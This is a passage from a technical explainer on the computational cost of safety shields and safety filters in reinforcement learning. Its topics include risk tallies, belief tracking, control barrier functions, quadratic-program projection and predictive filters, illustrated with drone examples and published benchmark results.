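The direct calculation assumes that the likely states have a roughly bell-shaped distribution. This assumption mostly held for the cart and pole, but when a robot had to avoid an obstacle, the predictions failed a statistical test of it at every step from 12 to 20. The guarantee also requires an accurate learned model, and the agent broke some constraints early in training, before the model had enough data.

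A fast check is of little use if the backup policy works from too few states. On a simulated one-legged robot meant to hop forward, the shield looked 100 steps ahead and kept the robot from falling. But it rejected the learned policy's action at every step, so the backup policy controlled the robot throughout.

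## Checks that depend on the past or on hidden state

If a limit covers the total risk of a whole run, a check has to account for the risks the agent has already taken. If the agent can't see exactly where it is, the check has to work out where it might be from everything the agent has observed. Both add work to each decision, and with some methods the work grows as the run gets longer.

### Four risks of 10%

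Suppose the drone's route passes four gaps between buildings. At each gap, it can either fly through, with a 10% chance of a collision, or take a detour with no risk. The total risk for the flight must not exceed 10%.

A check that ignores history computes a 10% collision risk at every gap, so it lets the drone fly through each time. The probability of flying through all four gaps without a collision is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, so the total risk is 34.4%.

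Lowering the threshold for each action to 2.5% would keep the total below 10%, but the check would then block all four gaps, even though the drone could fly through one and stay under that limit. Brorholt and colleagues accepted this weakness when they rebuilt shields from learned probabilities, leaving out past risk to keep the computation manageable.

### Keeping a running tally

Heck and colleagues describe a shield that keeps a tally of risk. Each action adds its extra risk over the safest alternative, multiplied by the probability of having reached that point. Flying through the first gap adds 0.10, which is the whole limit. The drone reaches the second gap with probability 0.9, so flying through it would add 0.09 and bring the tally to 0.19. The shield blocks this and permits only detours from then on.

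The program needs to store only the tally and the probability of the path so far. It updates both at each step, using lowest achievable risks calculated in advance. Recomputing the tally from the start of the run would take time proportional to |h||A||S|, where |h| is the length of the history. Updating it takes time proportional to |A||S|, so the time per decision does not grow with the history.

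### Why a safe shield must block some safe behaviour

The tally works at the four gaps because the drone can reach each one in only one way. Suppose instead that the limit is 5% and the wind blows the drone into a north street or a south street with equal probability. Each street has a shortcut with a 10% risk and a detour with none. A plan that takes the shortcut in only one of the streets has a total risk of 5%, which is within the limit, but a plan that takes the shortcut whichever street the drone enters has a total risk of 10%.

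When a drone in the north street chooses the shortcut, the shield can't determine what that drone would have done in the south street. If the shield permits both shortcuts, some drones will exceed the limit. If it blocks one, it interferes with a drone that was within the limit because it would have taken only that shortcut.

Heck and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and leave alone every agent that already obeys it. The shield lacks information about flights that never happened, which a faster computer could not supply. When the limit is zero, the shield from the safety game does both.

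The running tally permits both shortcuts, since each adds only 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. Heck and colleagues call this shield optimistic because it assumes the safest behaviour on every path the agent didn't take. Their pessimistic shield assumes the riskiest behaviour and measures how much safer the agent has been. It always keeps the total within the limit and takes about as long per step as the optimistic shield, but it blocks both shortcuts. It would let the drone fly through the last of the four gaps only after detours at the first three.

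The optimistic tally can fail badly. On a small map with a pit, an agent that moved at random fell in on 73.3% of runs without a shield and 73.1% with the tally, although the limit was 5%. The path probability includes the agent's own random choices, so it quickly shrinks. An agent that picks evenly among four moves has about a one-in-a-million chance of making any particular sequence of ten moves, so a risk taken after that adds almost nothing to the tally. The pessimistic shield was safe in every test but permitted about the same actions as the zero-risk shield.

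### Storing approved histories

Heck and colleagues get a better balance by storing a list of approved decisions, each made up of a history and a choice that the agent may make after it. The list starts empty, so at first the shield permits only the safest actions. The program then goes through a log of earlier runs. For each decision in the log, it calculates the highest total risk that any agent could reach if the shield also permitted that decision. It adds the decision to the list only if this risk is within the limit.

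In the example with two streets, the program approves whichever shortcut comes first in the log and rejects the other. Approving a useless risk early can therefore prevent the program from approving a useful one later.

Checking a choice takes time O(|h| × |J| × |A|), where |h| is the length of the history, |J| is the number of stored entries and |A| is the number of actions. With a 50-step history, 40,000 entries and four actions, the bound is 8 million operations. This bound assumes that the program compares the history with every entry. A program that stored the histories as a tree could follow one branch as the run unfolded and avoid most of this search.

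An online version builds the list while the agent is acting. It blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, then decides after the run whether to permit it in future. Approving choices during a run would be unsafe because, in the two-street example, the program would approve the shortcut in whichever street the drone was in, which amounts to permitting both.

The table shows how many checks per second each shield completed on one processor core, including the time to simulate the environment.

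| Model | States | Zero-risk shield | Running tally | Online list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 15 | 2,700 | 1,900 | 1,800 |
| Power management | 797 | 2,900 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| Drone delivery, first version | 1,859 | 2,700 | 1,800 | 700 |
| Drone delivery, second version | 87,000 | 2,200 | 1,500 | 900 |

The number of states had little effect, and the online list was slower on the smaller drone model than on the larger one. The length of the run mattered more. On the smaller drone model, the online shield completed 2,200 checks per second when runs lasted 10 steps but only 300 when they lasted 200, an average of less than 4 milliseconds per check. Heck and colleagues describe the slowdown as linear, so the total checking time for a run grows faster than the run's length.

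Checks also became faster as the list grew, because the shield blocked fewer choices and so needed fewer updates. Between 63,000 and 2 million construction steps, the speed rose from 500 to 800 checks per second on the smaller drone model and from 1,100 to 1,900 on the corridor. On the largest model it rose only from 800 to 900.

The next table compares the shields on the smaller drone model, with a limit of 20% and an agent trained only for reward.

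| Shield | Unsafe runs | Choices permitted | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | All | – |
| Zero-risk | 0% | 20.7% | 2 MB |
| Fixed threshold per action | 24.0% | Nearly all | 2 MB |
| Running tally | 24.2% | Nearly all | 4 MB |
| Online list | 16.0% | 53.8% | 432 MB |
| List built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% | 229 MB |
| Log-built list without histories | 5.4% | 23.9% | 194 MB |

The two lists that include histories were the only shields that stayed within the limit and still permitted more than half of the agent's choices. They used over 100 times as much memory as the zero-risk shield, although no shield in the study used more than 500 MB. In the worst case, the program adds an entry at every check, so memory use can keep growing with the number of decisions.

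Stored histories are useful only if the agent repeats them. When an agent moved at random on the same model, the list built from a log permitted 72.2% of choices, the same share as the zero-risk shield. A list that ignored history permitted 81.2% and stayed well within the limit, probably because its approvals applied no matter how the agent had reached a state.

### Adding a risk allowance to the state

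The agent can avoid the problem of the two streets if it decides in advance how to divide its risk between them. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a risk allowance q to each state, much as a planner can add the budget already spent. As in McMahan's 2025 planning algorithm, each action comes with an allowance for every possible next state, but here the agent learns how to choose them. The allowances must meet two conditions:

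- Their average, weighted by the probability of each next state, is at most q.
- None is lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state.

In the example with two streets, the drone starts with an allowance of 5%. It can assign 10% to the north street and nothing to the south, since 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0% = 5%. It may then take the shortcut only if the wind blows it north. In the example with four gaps, the drone starts with an allowance of 10%. A collision state always has an allowance of 100%, so flying through the first gap uses 0.1 × 100% = 10% and leaves nothing for the others. If the drone takes the detour, it keeps the full 10% for later.

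Every policy that chooses actions from the current state and allowance keeps the total risk within the limit, even while the agent is learning. If the smallest achievable risks are exact, the best such policy also earns as much reward as any safe policy for the original problem. In practice, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues approximate these risks before training, using a variant of value iteration that provides upper bounds. Ordinary value iteration approaches the risks from below, so it would underestimate them if stopped early.

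At run time, the agent stores one extra number and checks one weighted average, and neither task grows with the length of the run. But learning becomes harder, because each state now includes a continuous quantity and each action includes several. To make the method work with a neural network, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the fact that the agent never needs to randomize among more than two actions. With four moves, the network can choose from 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs, and it also chooses the allowances.

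The experiments covered six simulated tasks. The largest was a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states, even with the coins left out because they don't affect safety. The agent stayed within the limit throughout training on every task. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an agent with no constraint, and much more slowly on two bridge-crossing tasks where the direct route was too dangerous.

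Without a model, the agent has to estimate the smallest achievable cost from experience. *ProSh* (2025) does this and chooses the action with the lowest estimated cost if every action would exceed the remaining budget. The agent's expected cost can then exceed the budget by a small amount that depends on the error in the estimates. To prove a limit on risk, engineers would need to know how large that error could be.

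### When the agent can't see its state

A shield that looks up the agent's state doesn't work if the agent has only a blurred camera image. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives observations that may fit several states. A sequence of observations and actions can rule out some of the states that a single observation leaves possible.

The simplest record of this history is the set of states the agent could be in. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) updates this set after every action and observation. It permits an action only if the agent can stay safe and reach its goal from every set that could result. Updating the set requires only a list of which transitions and observations are possible, not their probabilities.

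Most of the computation happens in advance. Deciding whether a safe policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it needs exponential time in the worst case, whether or not P equals NP. A map with 36 cells has about 69 billion possible sets of cells, although an agent may encounter only a few of them. The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of ambiguous observations. The regional shields in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* limit how large each set can become.

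A belief assigns a probability to every state, whereas a set of possible states does not distinguish a state with a probability of 49% from one with a probability of 0.01%. After each step, the program uses the model to predict the next state's probabilities, then adjusts them to fit the new observation. With n states, each update takes at most about n² multiplications, however long the run has lasted.

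The calculation requires knowing how often the camera makes each mistake. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) estimates these error rates from a limited set of labelled images, so each rate is known only to within a range. Suppose the drone is either in open air or next to a building, and the probability of open air is between 40% and 60%. The camera then reports "clear", which it does 70–90% of the time in open air and 20–40% of the time next to a building. After this report, the probability of open air is 0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4), or 54%, in the worst case and 87% in the best case. Using the middle of each range gives 73%. A shield that requires an action to be safe with a probability of at least 60% will permit a move that is safe only in open air if it uses the middle figure, but block it if it uses the worst case.

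Tracking the exact set of possible beliefs soon becomes impractical because the number of extreme cases can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal compare three ways of avoiding this:

- Keep one belief, calculated from the estimated error rates.
- Keep up to 500 beliefs, updated with 100 random samples of the possible error rates at each step. This can miss the worst case.
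- Keep an upper and a lower bound on the probability of each state. The bounds always include the worst case, but the program has to solve a linear program to update each one.

They tested all three on TaxiNet, a simulated task in which a taxiing aircraft uses a camera to follow a runway's centre line. The model has 16 states, so the third method solves 32 linear programs to update its bounds, plus smaller ones for intermediate results and for each action it checks. The table also includes a shield that uses only the latest observation and the set-based shield by Carr and colleagues. A run counts as stuck if the shield blocks every action. For methods with an adjustable safety threshold, the table shows the setting with the fewest unsafe runs.

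| What the shield tracks | Time per check | Unsafe | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation | Microseconds | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Set of possible states | Microseconds | 9.0% | 91.0% | 0% |
| One belief | 9.4 microseconds | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49.0% |
| Sampled beliefs | 21.2 milliseconds | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47.0% |
| Bounds on beliefs | 83.1 milliseconds | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53.0% |

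Sampling took over 2,000 times as long as keeping one belief and reduced the share of unsafe runs by nine percentage points. Calculating bounds took four times as long as sampling and reduced the share by one more point, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with 200 runs per method. The bounds made more difference when Scarbro and Mangal searched for the most harmful error rates within the estimated ranges. The share of unsafe runs was then 37.5% with one belief, 34.5% with sampling and 27% with bounds.

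Some of the improvement came from stopping the agent. On a grid with 50 states and only three possible observations, switching from one belief to bounds cut the share of unsafe runs from 16% to 5.5%, but raised the share in which the agent got stuck from 52.5% to 80.5%. The share of runs completed safely fell by more than half.

Even the slowest method provides only a weak guarantee over many steps. If each action must be safe with a probability of at least 95%, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Guaranteeing 99% safety over 20 steps would require a threshold of about 99.95% per action, and the guarantee would still hold only if the true error rates were within the estimated ranges.

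The more thorough methods also became impractical as models grew. Calculating bounds was already infeasible on a pole-balancing task with 82 states. The bounds weren't needed there, because the observations almost identified the state and every other shield kept unsafe runs to 1.5% or less without getting stuck.

Refuel is a grid task with 344 states in which the agent can't directly observe whether it has run out of fuel. Both the bounds and the set-based shield were infeasible on it, the shield because there were too many possible sets to explore in advance. Keeping one belief still took less than a millisecond per check, while sampling took 383.9 milliseconds, which allows fewer than three decisions a second. At their safest settings, these two methods had no unsafe runs, but 84% of runs with one belief and all runs with sampling got stuck.

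## Correcting continuous actions

The drone on the grid has four moves, so a shield can test each one in turn. The motors of a real drone accept any setting within a range, so there are infinitely many actions to test, and engineers use a safety filter instead. A few inequalities define the permitted actions, and if the agent's choice violates one, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted action. With a single constraint, this takes a handful of multiplications. The computation grows when constraints interact, and it grows much more when the filter plans several steps ahead.

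### From a safe region to a limit on each action

Suppose a drone is flying straight at a wall and can set its speed directly. Let b be its distance from the wall in metres. One way to keep b above zero is to limit how fast it may shrink:

db/dt ≥ −αb

With α = 0.5 per second, the drone may approach at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away, and up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away. After t seconds, the distance is at least b(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. A larger α lets the drone fly faster and brake later.

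The same rule works for any region that engineers can describe with a smooth function b(x), positive inside the region and negative outside. In most vehicle models, the state changes at a rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action, f describes how the system moves without it, and g describes the effect of each input. By the chain rule, the condition becomes

∇b(x)·f(x) + ∇b(x)·g(x)u + αb(x) ≥ 0

If every safe state has at least one action that satisfies this condition, b is a control barrier function. The drone's state is known when it acts, so only u is unknown and the condition reduces to p·u ≥ q. This is linear in u even if the region is curved and the drone's motion is complicated. With two inputs, the permitted actions lie on one side of a straight line.

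Motors usually control acceleration, not speed, so the action u doesn't appear in db/dt. Engineers then apply the rule twice by defining b₂ = db/dt + α₁b and requiring db₂/dt ≥ −α₂b₂, a constraint that is again linear in u.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) warn in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that synthesizing a suitable function for this approach can take time exponential in the number of state variables. They add that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a continuous counterpart of the safety game, becomes infeasible with more than four state variables. Faster methods exist for linear systems. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) at Bosch took about a second to compute a safe set for a chain of five pendulums, which has ten state variables. Their set is an approximation that lies inside the largest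 safe set. A classical method for computing the largest set exactly hadn't finished after 24 hours.

### The nearest permitted action

If the agent proposes u₀, the filter looks for the action u that

- minimises ‖u − u₀‖², the squared distance from the agent's choice;
- satisfies pᵢ·u ≥ qᵢ for every constraint i from 1 to k.

This is a quadratic program (QP). With one constraint, it has a solution that anyone can work out by hand.

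Suppose a drone is 3 metres east and 4 metres north of the centre of a round tower of radius 4 metres. Let b be the squared distance from the centre minus the squared radius, which is 25 − 16 = 9. If the drone moves east at velocity u₁ and north at velocity u₂, b changes at a rate of 6u₁ + 8u₂. With α = 1, the condition is therefore 6u₁ + 8u₂ ≥ −9.

The agent proposes flying south at 3 metres per second, so u₀ = (0, −3). The left side is then −24, 15 too low. The smallest change that makes up the difference is in the direction (6, 8), because that direction raises the left side fastest. Since 6² + 8² = 100, the filter adds 15/100 of (6, 8), or (0.9, 1.2), and the drone flies at (0.9, −1.8). It still heads south, but it flies more slowly and veers away from the tower.

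In general, the filter adds p(q − p·u₀)/‖p‖² if p·u₀ is less than q, and nothing otherwise. This takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

The barrier condition must hold at every instant, but a computer applies it only at intervals. A drone that flies at 3 metres per second and corrects its course ten times a second covers 30 centimetres between corrections. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi et al., 2025) notes that engineers can tighten the constraint to cover this gap. The tighter constraint is still linear in u, so the problem takes no longer to solve.

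### Adding the limits of the motors

Suppose the drone can fly east at no more than 0.5 metres per second. Cutting the corrected velocity to (0.5, −1.8) violates the constraint, because 6 × 0.5 − 8 × 1.8 = −11.4, which is below −9. The drone has to slow down further, to (0.5, −1.5).

Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give an exact method for one safety constraint combined with upper and lower limits on each of n inputs. It replaces the search over n inputs with a search over a single number λ. Each input moves away from the agent's choice by λ times its coefficient in the constraint and stops if it reaches a limit. As λ grows, p·u never falls, so the filter only has to find the smallest λ that satisfies the constraint:

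1. Bring the agent's choice within the input limits. If it then satisfies the constraint, use it.
2. Set every input to whichever limit raises p·u most. If even this fails, no permitted action exists.
3. Calculate each value of λ at which an input reaches or leaves a limit, and sort these values.
4. Go through them in order until the constraint holds somewhere between two of them, then calculate λ exactly.

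In the example, the eastward speed reaches its limit at λ = 1/12, and the left side has by then risen from −24 to about −15.7. After that, only the southward speed can change, and the constraint holds at λ = 0.1875.

Each input contributes at most two values of λ, so the filter sorts at most 2n of them. Sorting takes O(n log n) time, and the final pass takes O(n). A general-purpose QP solver has no such fixed limit because it iterates until the remaining error is small enough.

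Autenrieb and colleagues tested the method on 2,560 random problems. With 32 inputs, its median time was 0.054 milliseconds, while two general-purpose methods in MATLAB took about 0.52 milliseconds. The new method solved all 1,920 problems that had a solution and correctly rejected the other 640. One of the general-purpose methods failed on 7 of the 1,920, each of them close to having no solution. These are typical times in MATLAB, and proving a limit on the running time for a particular flight computer would require a separate analysis.

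Rounding errors matter in borderline cases, since the true value might be slightly negative when the computed value is 0.000001. For a hard constraint, Autenrieb and colleagues propose checking the final action with interval arithmetic, which calculates a range certain to contain the true value. The filter then reports that the action is safe, that no safe action exists, or that the result is inconclusive.

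Having a permitted action now doesn't guarantee having one later. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle with five constraints on its position and speed and a maximum acceleration of 2 units in either direction. The filter allowed the vehicle to enter a state where one constraint required an acceleration of at least 2.6. Lowering the rates α kept the vehicle out of such states. A linear program, solved once in advance, then proved that every remaining state had a permitted acceleration.

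### Why the number of constraints matters less than it seems

With several constraints, the difficulty lies in finding out which ones affect the answer. The active set consists of the constraints that hold with equality at the solution. Once the filter knows the active set, it can treat those constraints as equations and ignore the rest, which leaves a small linear system to solve. The tower and the limit on eastward speed give four possible active sets:

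| Active constraints | Resulting velocity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, −3) | Too fast towards the tower |
| Tower | (0.9, −1.8) | Too fast to the east |
| Speed limit | (0.5, −3) | Too fast towards the tower |
| Both | (0.5, −1.5) | Satisfies both |

A candidate action that satisfies every constraint may still be further from the agent's choice than necessary, so the filter also calculates a multiplier for each active constraint. If a multiplier is negative, the filter could drop that constraint from the active set and move the action closer to the agent's choice without violating the constraint. Mestres and colleagues show that, if the active constraints are linearly independent, exactly one candidate satisfies every constraint and has no negative multipliers.

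With k constraints, there are 2^k possible active sets. But n inputs can satisfy at most n independent equations at once, so the filter can skip every set with more than n constraints.

| Constraints k | All sets | At most two active (two inputs) | At most three active (three inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 | 176 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 211 | 1,351 |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | 821 | 10,701 |

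For 20 constraints and two inputs, the 211 candidate active sets are the empty set, 20 single constraints and 190 pairs. The count is polynomial in the number of constraints, k, when the number of inputs is fixed, but it rises quickly with the number of inputs. Mestres and colleagues simulated three quadrotors flying among 16 obstacles, a problem with nine inputs, 72 constraints and up to about 99 billion candidate active sets.

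The exponential growth comes from enumerating the active sets. A QP solver doesn't need to list them, and it can solve problems of this kind in polynomial time. Mestres and colleagues compared the speed of the two approaches on 500 random problems of each of several sizes. Enumeration was faster with many inputs and few constraints, and the solver was faster with few inputs and many constraints. Their enumeration covered every subset of the constraints, so skipping the sets that are too large should speed it up most when there are few inputs.

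### Reusing the last active set

A drone's surroundings change little in a hundredth of a second, so the constraints that were active at the last step are usually active at the next. Mestres and colleagues use this to avoid most searches. At each step, their filter first tests the previous active set by solving one small system of equations and checking the other constraints, which takes time proportional to k. It searches for a new set only if the old one fails. Either way, the result is the exact solution of the QP.

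In a simulated aircraft with limits on its roll and yaw rates, the filter needed a fresh search at only 8 of 3,000 steps. The quadrotors had frequent close encounters and needed a fresh search at 112 of 2,000 steps. Reusing the active set made their filter 6.74 times as fast on average as calling a solver every time.

These savings reduce the average computation but not the worst case. When the active set changes, which tends to happen just as a new danger becomes relevant, the filter has to finish a full search before the aircraft can act. The filter in the aircraft example could also break a limit at a penalty, so that the QP would always have a solution. The aircraft stayed within its limits in the simulation, but such a filter doesn't enforce a hard constraint.

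Some systems can correct an action without a search. Mousavi and colleagues consider constraints that limit the same combination of inputs. If three rules require the rudder command to be at least 1, 2 and 4, a command that meets the last rule meets all three. For each combination, the filter takes the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit, then clips the agent's choice to that range. In a simulated aircraft, upper and lower limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways load gave six constraints. Sideslip and sideways load depended on the rudder in the same way, so the six constraints reduced to two ranges, and each decision took two clips and some fixed matrix multiplications.

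This shortcut changes which action counts as nearest. Clipping each range separately gives the exact solution only if the filter's distance measure makes the combinations independent. Engineers can always choose such a measure, but it may not divide a correction between the rudder and the other controls the way they would prefer.

### Solving the problem in advance for an electric motor

For the fastest systems, engineers can solve the QP before the system starts. Wabersich and colleagues did this for an electric motor whose controller sets voltages every 150 microseconds and must keep the currents within limits. Their barrier function measures how far the safe set could shrink towards its centre before the motor's state fell outside it. At each step, the filter limits any fall in this margin to no more than a chosen fraction.

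The solution depends on the two currents, the requested voltages and the margin. A program worked it out in advance for every combination of these values and divided the combinations into 127 regions, each with its own linear formula. At run time, the filter finds the region that contains the present values and applies its formula. This took an average of 14.5 to 23.7 microseconds on the test hardware, depending on the chosen fraction. The worst case across all 127 regions was 28.04 microseconds, or 19% of the time available.

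Such a table suits small systems, because each region corresponds to an active set and the number of regions can grow as quickly as the number of candidates in an enumeration. For the chain of five pendulums, Wabersich and colleagues instead solved a QP with 55 variables at each step. Each solve took 3.4 milliseconds on average, about 120 times the worst-case time for the motor. This was still fast enough, because the pendulums needed a new action only every 100 milliseconds.

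### Replacing, projecting or masking

Moving an unsafe action to the nearest permitted one is called projection. Krasowski and colleagues compared it with two alternatives:

| Method | What the filter does | What it has to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Swaps an unsafe action for a random permitted action or a known safe one | One check, plus a substitute if the action fails |
| Projection | Moves an unsafe action to the nearest permitted one | The solution of an optimisation problem |
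| Masking | Squeezes the whole range of actions into the permitted range | The permitted range at every step |

Suppose an input can range from −3 to 3 but only values from −1 to 1 are safe. Projection turns 2 into 1 and leaves 0.9 unchanged. Masking divides every input by 3, so 2 becomes 0.67 and 0.9 becomes 0.3, although 0.9 was already safe.

The three methods were each tested with five learning algorithms on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and all three prevented every violation. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened least often, even though it was the simplest method. Krasowski and colleagues note that a fixed safe action, such as one from a backup policy, may be the only option when there is too little time to compute the permitted set. Their version of masking required the permitted range to be a box with the same centre as the full range,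 which can exclude many safe actions.

A later method, ray masking, handles permitted sets of more shapes by pulling every action towards a central point of the set. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) measured how much computation ray masking and projection added to 10,000 training steps on a pendulum. The table gives the time as a multiple of training without a filter. SHAC learns from the gradients of the simulator, while PPO and SAC learn from sampled experience.

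| Learning algorithm | Projection | Ray masking |
|---|---|---|
| SHAC | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| PPO | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SAC | 4.8 | 7.5 |

These figures differ greatly from the motor's 28 microseconds, partly because of the software. Walter and colleagues used CVXPY, a general-purpose tool that translates a problem into the form a solver needs, and they expect custom code to be faster. The pendulum has only one input, so its permitted actions form an interval and projection means clipping a number to that interval. A program written for this task could probably have done that much faster. Simulating a pendulum also takes little computation, which inflates the ratios.

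Ray masking took longer because the filter had to solve a separate optimisation problem at every step to find a central point of the permitted set. If engineers specify the permitted set directly, its centre is already known and ray masking needs much less computation.

Filters can also change how many steps an agent needs to learn. On the pendulum, SHAC needed about 12,800 steps without a filter, 23,360 with projection and 27,392 with ray masking to reach the same average return. Multiplying the increase in steps by the increase in time per step suggests that training took about 9 times as much computation with projection and 21 times as much with ray masking. PPO needed about the same number of steps with or without a filter, but it learned the task well only with a filter.

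### Projection inside the network

Some researchers make projection the last layer of the policy network, so that the network learns with the correction included. When the agent acts, the layer solves the same QP that a separate filter would. During training, it also has to calculate how a small change in the proposed action would change the corrected one.

A program could compute the gradient of the solver's solution by backpropagating through every iteration, but it would need to store them all. Walter and colleagues instead differentiate the equations that the solution satisfies, which takes a fixed amount of memory regardless of the number of iterations. The trained policy doesn't need to compute this gradient.

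Projection can also hide information from the learner. If the agent proposes 2 or 3 and the limit is 1, the corrected action is 1 either way, so the learner can't tell that 2 was closer to being safe. When there is only one control input, the learner gets no signal at all while its proposals are out of range. Two of ten pendulum runs with projection got stuck, compared with one of ten without it. Adding a penalty for the size of the correction restores the signal and needs hardly any computation.

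Krasowski and colleagues describe a method, developed by Cheng and colleagues in 2019, for solving fewer QPs. A second network predicts the correction and applies it before the filter checks the action. The adjusted action is often safe, so the filter can skip the optimisation. The filter still corrects any action that fails the check, so a poor prediction adds computation time but doesn't let an unsafe action through.

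### Planning several steps at each decision

A barrier function has to contain everything the filter needs to know about future danger. When engineers can't find one, they can use predictive control, which plans h actions at every decision, takes the first and then plans again from the new state. A predictive safety filter chooses the plan whose first action is nearest to the agent's choice. The plan must meet three conditions:

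- Each predicted state follows from the one before it, according to the model.
- Every predicted state and action stays within its limits.
- The last state lies in a terminal set, where a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

If the solver finds no such plan at the next step, the agent follows the rest of the previous plan, which still ends in the terminal set. Model predictive shielding gives a similar guarantee with less computation because it tests one fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan.

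The number of variables grows with the number of steps in the plan, h. Wabersich and colleagues tested an 80-step filter that keeps a car in its lane. The car's model has six state variables and one input, so the plan contains 80 × 7 = 560 variables.

Solving time grows more slowly with h when the solver uses the order of the steps. Solving N equations by ordinary elimination takes roughly N³ operations. A dense solver allows for any of the 560 variables to affect any other, so it needs about 176 million operations per iteration. Each state depends directly only on the state and action just before it, so a structured solver can work through the plan one step at a time, using about 7³ operations per step and 27,440 in total. Doubling h doubles the work for a structured solver and multiplies it by eight for a dense one.

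The car's filter took 5.95 milliseconds per decision, about 12% of the 50 milliseconds between decisions. Wabersich and colleagues also trained a neural network to approximate the planning problem. Using it to test 128 candidate steering angles took 5.47 milliseconds, only slightly less than the exact filter. The network takes the same time at every step, but its approximation errors mean the limits are no longer hard.

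Krasowski and colleagues point out that predictive filters have trouble with moving obstacles because a terminal set that is safe now may not stay safe. They add that engineers working on fast systems often have to restrict robust predictive control, which accounts for disturbances, to linear models.

Predictive control can also serve as the final stage of a policy. *CA-AC-MPC* (Buo, Cammarota and colleagues, 2026) studies a racing drone whose neural network outputs the coefficients of a cost function. An optimiser then plans the motor commands that minimise this function. The optimiser has to run at every decision, which makes the policy much slower than a network that outputs commands directly, and training requires millions of these runs.

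In each round, the optimiser simulates the current plan, works backwards through the steps to improve it, then tests the improved version. In an older implementation, a Python program went through the steps one by one and started separate operations on the graphics processor for each. Each operation took only a few microseconds, so starting one could take longer than doing its arithmetic. If each of the three phases needs one operation per step, a 20-step plan with ten rounds needs 600 operations.

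Buo and colleagues wrote custom code that runs each phase as a single operation, which reduces the 600 operations to 30. In their simulations, this made the whole system 10 to 100 times faster, and the drone's lap times about matched those of a plain network. The amount of arithmetic still grows with h, because the backward pass has to handle the steps in order.

This optimiser enforces only upper and lower limits on the drone's inputs and has no constraint that keeps the drone away from obstacles. Its running time is therefore the time needed to plan a fast lap, and most of that work would remain if Buo and colleagues removed the limits.

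## Searching for plans under constraints

Shields and safety filters add time to each decision, but a program that searches through many plans can save time by enforcing constraints. Once it rejects the first few steps of a plan, it can skip every plan that begins with those steps. It saves time overall only if the checks take less time than the searching they prevent.

### When a check pays for itself

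A search program builds plans one step at a time. The partial plans form a tree, and the subtree below each one contains all the ways of continuing it. Suppose a check takes time c and rejects a fraction r of the partial plans it tests. Without the check, the program would examine N further partial plans below each rejected one and spend time t on each. The check saves time on average if

c < r × N × t

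For example, suppose the drone's planner spends 10 microseconds on each partial plan, and a check takes 50 microseconds and rejects 5% of them. The check breaks even when N is 50 / (0.05 × 10), or 100. With four possible moves at each step, it pays only if the plan has at least four steps left:

| Steps left | Partial plans below | Average time saved per check | Worth 50 microseconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
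| 2 | 20 | 10 microseconds | No |
| 3 | 84 | 42 microseconds | No |
| 4 | 340 | 170 microseconds | Yes |
| 6 | 5,460 | 2,730 microseconds | Yes |

N counts only the partial plans that the program would have examined. If another check would have rejected the same plan one step later, the early check saves little. Two checks that reject mostly the same plans therefore save hardly more than one, but take twice as long. A program can skip an early check that takes more time than it saves, as long as it tests the finished plan against every hard constraint before the agent acts on it.

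PRODIGY, a problem-solving program described in a 1988 book by Steven Minton, learned rules for avoiding dead ends. At each step it had to compare all its rules with the current state, so as the rules accumulated, it could become slower than it was without them. Minton addressed this by valuing each rule by the search effort it saves minus the effort of using it, as Zito-Wolf (1991) explains in *Book Review*.

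### Three ways to solve a colouring problem

A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, a set of possible values for each variable (its domain), and constraints on which combinations of values are allowed. A solution gives every variable a value without breaking any constraint.

Suppose the drone company has to choose a radio channel for each of four depots. Depot A's equipment can use red or blue, B's can use red, green or blue, and C's and D's can use red or green. Depots close to each other need different channels. A is close to all the others, and C is close to D. This is a graph-colouring problem with four variables and four constraints.

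*Backtracking* chooses a channel for each depot in turn and checks it against the earlier choices. If A is red and B is green, C has to be green, and then neither of D's channels works. The program goes back and makes B blue, but D still has no channel that works. It then goes back further and tries blue for A, which leads to a solution with B and C red and D green.

After each choice, *forward checking* deletes the channels that conflict with it from the remaining depots' options. Making A red leaves C and D with only green. The program doesn't compare C with D until it gives C its channel, so it still tries both of B's remaining channels before rejecting red for A.

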